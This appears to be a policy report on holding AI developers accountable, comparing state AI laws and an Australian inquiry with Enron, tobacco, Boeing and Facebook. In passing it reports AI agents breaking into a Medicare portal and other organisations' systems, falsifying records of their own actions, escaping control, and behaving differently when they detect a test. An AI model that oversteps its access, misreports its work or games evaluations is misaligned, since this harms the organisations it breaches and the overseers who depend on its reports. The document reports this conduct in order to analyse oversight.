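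Knowingly giving false answers to a congressional investigation can be a crime, but a company doesn't commit one by refusing to answer a committee's letter. To compel an answer, the committee has to issue a subpoena. If the company still refuses, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute it for contempt, and the department may decline.

Congress can be much more forceful when both parties are angry. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang for more than three hours about Nvidia chips reaching China. It also approved a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he failed to appear on 17 December. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reported that no senator audibly dissented.

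According to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, so the future of his inquiry will depend on Democrats.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

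- publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- regularly send that office a summary of the risks from models they use internally

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

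The duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither, as far as anyone knows. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their actions, but the company's lawyers could argue that these falsifications were too minor to qualify. That uncertainty may help explain why Bonta based his November lawsuit on consumer protection and public nuisance law.

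New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

Neither law requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that under state laws, companies largely write their own safety plans and are then expected to follow them. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply by following it. Still, a published plan gives the attorney general something definite to enforce, and a company can no longer abandon it without publishing a justification.

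### The Medicare breach in Australia

In Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, and a parliamentary committee questioned the company in public less than four months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed much of the sequence from government documents:

- **19 June (18 June in the United States):** An internal agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
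- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing past tests and training.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it.
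- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified before parliament's joint committee on AI.

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after finding the breach to tell the agency. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required notice by 15 August, but the New York and California laws require companies to report to the state, not to the victim.

OpenAI apologised at the hearing. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but admitted it should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

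OpenAI also promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even when it has only partial information. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training and had alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The alert is better evidence of change than the apology, since the state government can confirm when OpenAI contacted it.

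Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon instead, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An Australian committee has little practical power over someone in San Francisco. The inquiry committee also couldn't fine OpenAI for the breach or the delay, or independently check the company's account of its internal tests, including its explanation of why the agent broke in.

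The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. It has also considered mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They showed that there were delays at OpenAI and that the warning had moved slowly through the government.

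### Limits on what public bodies can do

As the Medicare case shows, a regulator may not know there is anything to investigate until the company reports it. To depend less on developers, the European Commission is building secure environments in which it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This should help it check claims about a model's abilities. It will help less with breaches that a company has kept quiet, because uncovering those would require internal records or a whistleblower.

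The Commission will also need enough people who can interpret the results. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Three outside investigators couldn't read all the records of the Hugging Face attack, so even 160 people would have to choose their cases carefully.

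Confidentiality makes it hard for the public to judge how well these bodies use their powers. If nothing happens after an inquiry, outsiders can't tell whether the company gave good answers or the regulator gave up. The Commission didn't name the companies that received its August requests, the FTC declined to discuss its investigation, and California's public records law doesn't cover incident reports under SB 53. There are good reasons for this confidentiality, since naming a company could damage it before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and a published incident report could help hackers.

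The EU has more leverage over foreign companies than Australia does because it can shut them out of a much larger market. But using that power has political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

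### Objections about conflicting rules and premature standards

Companies complain that overlapping laws make them do the same work several times, which is one reason many want federal preemption of state laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, partly addressed this complaint by modelling the final RAISE Act on California's SB 53. California can also let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

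Although the two states' ordinary deadlines differ, a developer could meet both by reporting every serious incident within 72 hours. Differing definitions are a bigger problem, because a company might have to investigate the same event under several legal tests while still trying to contain it.

The other objection is that regulators are setting standards before anyone knows how to measure the risks. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The company said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code.

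The Commission has partly accepted this argument. It proposed giving companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, because technical standards weren't ready, and the EU postponed those rules until December 2027. But the EU kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Developers that don't sign the code can still comply in other ways, though Christoph notes that they should expect more requests for information.

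The objection is strongest when a regulator has to decide whether a model is safe enough. It is much weaker for incident reporting, because a company can tell a government that it has broken into a government website without a mature science of AI risk. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures, and that a mandatory standard would set "clear expectations".

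## Enron and the reform of financial auditing

Congress set mandatory standards for companies' financial controls in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had experienced directors, a leading audit firm, outside lawyers and a good credit rating, yet it published false accounts for every year from 1997 to 2001. Some commentators now say the AI industry's financing resembles Enron's, and others say AI developers should have their safety controls audited, as companies have had their financial controls audited since Enron's collapse.

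### How Enron hid debts and losses

The most detailed account is *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry that Enron's board commissioned from three of its members. Enron was buying power plants and other assets that would take years to earn money. Borrowing more would have threatened the credit rating its trading business depended on, and selling new shares would have reduced earnings per share. So Enron put investments into separate companies and partnerships, called special-purpose entities, and kept their debts out of its own accounts.

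This was legal as long as an independent owner controlled the entity and at least 3% of its capital was independent money that remained at risk throughout.

Chewco, which Enron set up in 1997, failed the 3% test. Enron ran an investment fund jointly with a California pension fund and wanted to buy the pension fund out. Without a new partner, it would have had to add the investment fund's debt to its own. Chewco, managed by an Enron employee named Michael Kopper, therefore bought the stake for $383 million, using:

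- $240 million from Barclays, a bank, which Enron guaranteed
- $132 million from the investment fund itself
- $11.5 million in supposedly independent capital, almost exactly 3%

Enron couldn't find an outside investor for the last part. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays lent the rest under documents that let the bank call it a loan and Enron call it equity. Barclays also wanted security, so the investment fund deposited $6.6 million in cash in accounts pledged to the bank.

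For every $100 Chewco spent, it needed $3 of independent money at risk. Cash protected $1.72 of that, leaving at most $1.28 at risk, so Enron should have counted the debts of both Chewco and the investment fund as its own from the start. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it added $711 million to its 1997 debt and cut that year's profit by $28 million, or more than a quarter.

Other entities hid losses. Suppose Enron owned shares worth $100 million, and an entity promised to cover any fall in their value. If the shares fell to $60 million, the entity would owe Enron $40 million, and Enron would report no loss. But the entity would pay mainly with Enron's own stock, so Enron was insuring itself. If Enron's stock fell too, the entity couldn't pay.

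Enron's stock did fall. A group of these entities, known as the Raptors, had supplied more than 80% of its reported pre-tax earnings in the second half of 2000. Enron closed them in September 2001, announced a $544 million charge in October and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

### The checks that failed

Enron's directors knew about one of the worst conflicts of interest and approved it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran two partnerships that traded with Enron, so he could earn more when Enron got a worse deal. The board set aside the company's conflict-of-interest rules for him and told senior officers and its own committees to review the transactions. Powers and Troubh found these reviews brief and superficial. One committee was supposed to check how much Fastow earned from the partnerships, which was at least $30 million, but nobody asked him until October 2001, after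 press reports.

Powers and Troubh blamed the directors for not asking more questions, but not for being unaware of information that managers had withheld, such as Kopper's role in Chewco. A US Senate subcommittee was harsher in its July 2002 report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*. It found more than a dozen warning signs that directors should have acted on, and noted that the auditors had told directors in 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk. The directors maintained that management had misled them.

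Those auditors came from Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen earned $5.7 million over several years for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships, so it was auditing transactions it had helped to design. In February 2001, an internal Andersen email raised concerns about how Enron disclosed these deals. A week later, the partner in charge told the board's audit committee that the firm had reviewed whether the disclosures were adequate. In Andersen's defence, its chief executive testified that the firm hadn't known about the cash backing Chewco's capital.

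Rating agencies kept Enron at investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt, according to The New Indian Express' *Circular logic*. The agencies earned their fees from the companies they rated. Most Wall Street analysts who covered the company were still recommending its shares in October 2001, and many worked for banks that wanted Enron's business.

In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Enron asked Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the deals in question, to look into her concerns. The two agreed that the lawyers wouldn't second-guess Andersen's accounting, and the lawyers saw no need for a wider investigation.

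These checks were less independent than they looked. Andersen's approval reassured both the directors and the lawyers. Andersen relied on information from Enron's managers, while analysts and rating agencies relied on accounts that Andersen had audited. A false statement by a manager could therefore get past all of these checks. AI companies face the same danger when a safety committee, an evaluator and a regulator all work from the developer's own summary of an incident.

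Powers and colleagues also had limited access, because they couldn't compel anyone to talk and Fastow, Kopper and Andersen mostly declined to. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee during the events, so he left the other two to judge the board.

As investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen's staff destroyed documents about the company, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

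### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed an even larger accounting fraud. Most of it applies only to listed companies and their auditors. Its main provisions match the failures at Enron closely:

| Failure at Enron | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Top executives distanced themselves from the partnerships | The chief executive and finance chief certify each regular report, and face up to 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certification |
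| Controls on Fastow's deals worked poorly | Management assesses its financial controls every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives its own opinion on them |
| Andersen depended on Enron for consulting income | Auditors can't sell audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation or the design of financial systems |
| The accounting profession largely policed itself | A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects and disciplines firms that audit listed companies |
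| Watkins had little legal protection | Listed companies can't punish employees for reporting suspected fraud, and must let them complain confidentially to the audit committee |

Auditing a control means testing whether a procedure works, rather than whether a reported number is correct. If a company requires two managers to approve any payment above $1 million, an auditor can pick 50 such payments and check for both approvals. If many lack the second one, the control has failed, even if every payment was genuine. A company must disclose a "material weakness", which NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses* describes as a gap serious enough that a major accounting error might go undetected.

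Nvidia had to make such a disclosure in December 2026. It missed the deadline for a quarterly report because of weak internal controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The company said senior managers hadn't set the right tone and had failed to report relationships as its policy required. It had found no errors in its published accounts, but told investors to stop relying on its earlier assurances about its controls. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reported that the accounting firm PwC's audit of those controls could no longer be relied on either.

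The Act worked here in that investors learned of a serious failure before anyone had found a false figure. But PwC had missed the problem in its audit, probably because auditors can't easily test for relationships that executives keep secret.

### Benefits and costs of the Act

Researchers still disagree about whether the Act was worth its cost. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than a decade of studies. They found that financial reporting had probably improved and that compliance had become cheaper, but they couldn't say whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Congress had applied most of the Act to nearly every listed company at once, so researchers had few unaffected companies to compare them with.

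In 2010, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, because those below the line got extra time before they had to report on their controls. The companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but the cost of complying lowered the market value of small companies overall.

Small companies never had to hire an auditor to check their controls, because regulators kept delaying the requirement and Congress then exempted them permanently. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that the exemption had saved these companies about $388 million in audit fees. But some had probably reported sound controls when theirs were weak, and the researchers estimated the resulting loss of earnings at about $719 million. The second estimate depends on guessing which companies had hidden weaknesses, but the study is still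 a reason to doubt that a company's assessment of itself can replace an outside one.

Cost is a weaker objection for AI developers than for small companies. In 2009, the SEC's staff estimated that complying with the rules on controls cost an average of about $2.3 million a year for companies that also needed an auditor's opinion. Anthropic earns that much in under 20 minutes. Safety audits might cost far more, but Anthropic already expects to spend at least $1 billion on outside evaluation over five years.

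The whistleblower provision disappointed its supporters. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in the Act's first three years, employees won only 3.6% of the cases the Labor Department decided at the first stage. The new regulator also kept finding poor audits. In 2023, its inspectors judged that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed, though the accounts were not necessarily wrong.

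Scandals continued after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Gadinis lists the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 among the cases in which insiders knew of the problems first. Most of the Act didn't apply to FTX because it was a private company.

### Is AI financing like Enron's?

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who had bet against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused Nvidia and other companies of questionable accounting. He complained, among other things, that Nvidia invested in companies that bought its chips. Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that it did not use special-purpose entities to hide debt and inflate revenue, and that its only guarantee of another company's obligations was capped at $860 million, according to Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*.

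Burry stood by his analysis but said he wasn't calling Nvidia another Enron. "It is clearly Cisco," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. Cisco sold networking equipment during the internet boom of the 1990s and lent some customers the money to buy it. Cisco wasn't a fraud, but its shares lost most of their value when demand collapsed.

Elizabeth Lopatto of *The Verge* made a closer comparison, suggesting that CoreWeave and similar cloud companies might take on risks for Nvidia as Chewco did for Enron, according to TechSpot. But CoreWeave has its own shareholders and publishes its own accounts. The Verge's *Nvidia’s ‘I’m Not Enron’ memo has people asking a lot of questions* accepts that the cloud companies' debts aren't Nvidia's and that Nvidia's behaviour is legal. The concern is that Nvidia benefits while other companies carry the debt.

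Nvidia's sale to Valor Compute Infrastructure is a better test. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia put about $1.9 billion into Valor and sold it $5.4 billion of equipment, which Valor leased to xAI. If all of Nvidia's money went towards the purchase, Nvidia financed about 35% of its own sale, and the other $3.5 billion came from elsewhere. At Chewco, less than 2% of the money was independent and at risk. Valor also received real equipment, which xAI is using, whereas the Raptors mainly produced accounting gains. The sale would look much worse if Nvidia had secretly promised to cover the other investors' losses, but there is no public evidence that it did.

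One part of Nvidia's denial is out of date. By late 2026, the company had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, more than 130 times the figure in its memo. But it disclosed these guarantees, and investors could work out that it might owe a great deal if its customers failed.

The National Law Review's *Big Tech's AI Commitments* makes the same distinction for the wider industry. It discusses a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that nine companies have about $3 trillion in AI spending and commitments that don't yet appear on their balance sheets. The newspaper could calculate this total because the companies had reported the commitments to the SEC, whereas Enron concealed debts and losses that it should have recorded.

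Disclosure isn't a complete answer. Enron mentioned Fastow's partnerships in its public filings, but in language too obscure for readers to understand. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet against housing before 2008, worries about something similar in AI. Financial Express' *'Big Short' investor Steve Eisman sees old Wall Street trick in AI* reports that he thinks Nvidia's investments in its customers are "all out in the open" but that companies use special-purpose entities to obscure debt from rating agencies. Tiger Brokers' *NVIDIA Denies "Vendor Financing" Claims, But Short Sellers Remain Skeptical* reports that Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron before it failed, has also likened the off-balance-sheet borrowing of Meta and xAI to Enron's.

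Meta's Hyperion data centre illustrates the problem. According to Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, the bonds that fund it run for about 24 years, while Meta's first lease lasts four. To know who would bear a loss, a reader has to estimate what the site would be worth if Meta left. Meta still has a much better case than Enron did for keeping the debt off its balance sheet, because outside funds own most of the venture and, after Enron, accountants replaced the 3% rule with a broader test.

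The SEC's staff are now examining potential accounting issues at Nvidia, but Reuters couldn't establish which ones (*US SEC's Nvidia probe focuses on potential accounting irregularities*). Many such investigations close without any action. International Business Times UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) reports that the agency is also checking whether AI companies in general have told investors enough about their risks. Unless investigators find concealment, the industry resembles Enron in its complexity and its dependence on rising share prices, but not in fraud. Those two traits could still be very expensive for investors. Nvidia seems to accept some of the criticism. Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive,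 said in November that the company would be far more selective about financing deals.

### Can auditors check safety controls as they check accounts?

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang proposed in The Korea Times that the Act's model be extended to AI safety, arguing that safety depends on a company's organisation as well as its technology. She sees the four breaches by Anthropic's models as organisational failures, which securities rules already try to prevent. She also expects investors to demand better safety practices when people's pensions depend on AI companies.

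Several parts of the Act would work well for AI. A ban on selling other services to audit clients would probably stop Accenture from assessing Anthropic while building a business on Claude. A regulator could inspect evaluators' work, so that companies couldn't just hire the most lenient evaluator. A duty to disclose material weaknesses would fill a gap in current law, because a developer might have to admit, before anyone was hurt, that its monitoring didn't work.

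Auditing AI developers' safety would be difficult because there are no agreed standards to measure it against. American accountants, by contrast, had spent decades by 2002 developing agreed rules on how to record a sale or a debt. They also had a widely used framework for judging financial controls, published in 1992, which companies and auditors could apply once the Act took effect. London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom* says most organisations' AI policies are internal guidelines with no outside verification or shared standards. It is mainly about companies that use AI and their effects on society, but developers' safety policies have a similar problem, since each company sets its own thresholds.

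Financial accounts are also easier to verify than claims about AI models. An auditor can ask a company's bank whether it has $500 million in cash, but no outside record can settle a developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to deceive users. An accounting error can be measured in dollars, which helps an auditor decide whether it matters. Researchers have no comparable unit for deciding whether one escaped agent is a minor fault or a sign of something much worse.

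Agreed standards wouldn't be enough alone. Enron faced a precise 3% rule and designed Chewco to appear to satisfy it. A rule requiring developers to report any escape lasting more than an hour might encourage them to count one long escape as several short ones. Auditors would need the authority to examine what happened as well as whether the company had met the threshold.

Zhang's choice of securities law also creates a gap. OpenAI is private, so rules for listed companies might not apply to it until it sells shares to the public. Even at listed developers, investors might ignore a weakness that endangered other people but not the share price. Zhang says shareholders can hold managers accountable, but outside shareholders can't outvote the founders at Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. Congress could avoid part of this problem by applying the rules to every developer above a certain size,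 listed or not.

Executives could start certifying facts before researchers agree on how to measure safety. A chief executive can't honestly certify that a model is safe, but could certify that staff had investigated every serious alert and that the company had disclosed every known escape. At OpenAI, a quarterly certificate would have given Altman a personal reason to make sure alerts like the one of 27 June reached him, even if he didn't have to sign it until after the attack on Hugging Face.

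## Tobacco, Boeing and Facebook: companies that knew more about harm than the public did

Cigarette companies, Boeing and Facebook had internal evidence that their products could hurt the people who used them, whereas Enron mainly deceived its investors. Outsiders took between two and 45 years to obtain this evidence. AI companies also know things about their models that the public doesn't, so these cases help readers judge who might discover a hidden danger and how long that might take.

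### How tobacco companies denied what they knew

On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With the help of a public relations firm, they set up a research committee to keep insisting that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Three weeks later, they took out full-page newspaper advertisements, which Frontline reproduces in *A Frank Statement*. In them, the companies conceded that qualified doctors had run the latest experiments on mice but said cancer researchers didn't consider the experiments conclusive.

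That was a defensible position in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a federal racketeering case against the industry, Judge Kessler (2006) found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but that the companies had privately recognised the growing evidence before then. In *The writings of Richard Kluger*, the historian quotes a 1961 memo in which Philip Morris's head of research wrote that practically every class of compound in smoke contained carcinogens.

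The tobacco companies' knowledge was furthest ahead of the public's on addiction and "low-tar" cigarettes. *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2009), which upheld most of Kessler's judgment, summarises the evidence. By the early 1970s, the companies knew that people who switched to low-tar brands took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in about as much tar as before. For some time the companies understood this better than regulators did, yet they still advertised the brands to worried smokers as a healthier choice.

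No federal agency could routinely demand the tobacco companies' research. The FTC regulated cigarette advertising, but the Food and Drug Administration had no clear authority over cigarettes until 2009. Academic scientists could study smokers, but they couldn't see what the companies had learned about nicotine. The companies also paid for studies and expert witnesses through organizations that looked independent, and some of their employees and lawyers destroyed documents.

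Lawsuits and leaks eventually exposed all this. Lawyers for a smoker's family confronted Philip Morris with the 1961 memo at a trial in 1988. In 1994, an anonymous source sent a professor thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Minnesota sued the industry the same year, and the companies had to hand over tens of millions of pages before the case settled in 1998.

The companies agreed the same year to pay 46 other states at least $206 billion over 25 years. The federal government won no money in its case. It had sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering statute allowed judges only to prevent future violations. Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for over 50 years, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She rejected the government's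 claim that the companies had deliberately kept less dangerous cigarettes off the market. Philip Morris and its parent, Altria, said that neither the law nor the evidence supported much of her decision, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. Tobacco shares reached new highs after the ruling, FindLaw noted.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, Kessler did order the companies to drop words such as "light" and "low tar", keep their internal documents online until September 2016, and publish corrections. She refused to appoint a monitor to investigate and restructure them. The companies appealed for years, and the corrections appeared in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, more than six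 decades after the industry's first advertisements.

### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

Dario Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies could end up like cigarette or opioid companies if they knew of dangers and kept quiet about them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla likened technology companies' funding of academic AI ethics research to the tobacco industry's funding of scientists.

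The tobacco companies committed fraud by publicly denying what they accepted in private. AI executives, by contrast, often warn investors and legislators that their technology could cause a catastrophe. No publicly known document shows that an AI company publicly denied a danger it was privately convinced of. In its lawsuit, California makes a narrower accusation of this kind about OpenAI's assurances on testing, but the state has yet to prove it.

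A general warning about AI, however, is a poor substitute for telling people about a particular incident. OpenAI's leaders had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, yet the company took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. General warnings also do a company little harm and may even help it commercially, because they make its product sound powerful. In court, they could make it harder to prove that the company hid the danger, but also harder for the company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

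Low-tar brands are a closer parallel to AI than the tobacco industry's denials about cancer. Regulators measured tar with machines that puffed in a fixed way, but people smoked differently, so a brand could do well on the test without being safer. AI models may likewise behave better when they recognise a test. AI developers have at least disclosed this problem, whereas cigarette companies used the flaw in the tar test to sell more cigarettes. But a company that used such tests to market its model as the safer choice would be making a similar claim, and would need better evidence.

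Tobacco and AI companies are less alike in the research they fund. Tobacco companies paid for "special projects" to get favourable results for use in court. AI companies pay for a lot of research that finds faults in their own models, though the money may still discourage researchers from asking some questions.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The larger engines Boeing put on its 737 to make the 737 MAX changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air.

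The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if the flight-control software MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. Boeing kept the design and left MCAS out of the manuals for pilots. It had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if that training proved necessary.

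The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should have caught this, since it had to certify the plane before anyone could sell it. But it delegated much of the work to about 1,500 Boeing employees and had an office of about 45 people oversee them. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Several of the employees representing the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the committee's five main explanations for the crashes.

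On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches to use. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. After the crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, most other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

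The House committee then spent 18 months investigating what Boeing had known. It obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen official interviews and heard from many whistleblowers. Democratic staff wrote the final report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Others have blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. The committee acknowledged concerns about both, but noted that three of the four pilots had flown 737s for thousands of hours.

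### What the crashes cost Boeing and its directors

In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA. Less than a tenth of that was a fine, and most of the rest went to airlines as compensation.

Pension funds also brought a derivative suit in Delaware. In September 2021, a judge allowed them to pursue their *Caremark* claim, that directors had failed to monitor a central risk. The funds alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss it regularly, and at first treated the Lion Air crash as a public relations problem. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the full amount. The settlement also required Boeing to add a director with safety experience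 and appoint an ombudsperson for employees who worked on certification.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about critical details of their flight-control systems, and requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. Even after these reforms, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA responded by capping production, a more forceful step than it had taken after the Lion Air crash.

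### Do AI companies certify themselves as Boeing did?

Corporate-law scholars have cited the Boeing suit as a model for holding directors responsible for failures involving AI. That model fits a board that ignores safety altogether, but it would be harder to use against one that discussed a danger and misjudged it.

Comparing AI oversight to delegated certification makes AI companies look more closely regulated than they are, because the FAA could refuse to certify a plane, while no American agency has to approve a frontier model before release. OpenAI's internal risk review group doesn't represent a regulator, even in theory. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, but they can't stop a release.

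Delegation wasn't necessarily a mistake. American airlines became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers, and the agency could never have hired enough engineers of its own. An AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator could use a company's staff for routine checks, as long as they could report bad results directly to the regulator and their employer couldn't punish them for it.

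Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that if such a plane could comply, the rules were badly flawed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have a similar weakness, because developers write their own safety plans.

AI would also be harder to investigate in some ways. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the flight data. A model that enters another organisation's system may go unnoticed for months, as happened in one of the breaches by Anthropic's models. A regulator could take a model out of use, much as it would ground a plane, if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but not if anyone can download its files.

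### What Facebook knew about users' data

In September 2015, Facebook employees raised concerns that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was collecting people's data improperly. *The Guardian* reported that December that the firm was using data taken from Facebook. Facebook told the firm to delete the data but didn't inform the affected users, up to 87 million people, until 2018. By then Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy, had given his account to the press.

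A 2012 FTC order required an independent check of Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the checks, and in 2017 it concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. That conclusion covered the period in which Facebook had learned about Cambridge Analytica. An outside check on an AI company could fail in the same way if the evaluator assessed written procedures and relied on managers to report problems.

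In July 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, for violating the 2012 order. A new order also required an independent privacy committee on the board, whose members Zuckerberg can't remove by himself. He must certify every quarter that the company is complying. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it didn't change Facebook's business model or hold Zuckerberg personally liable. Facebook's shares had risen when the size of the fine leaked, so investors seem to have expected a harsher penalty.

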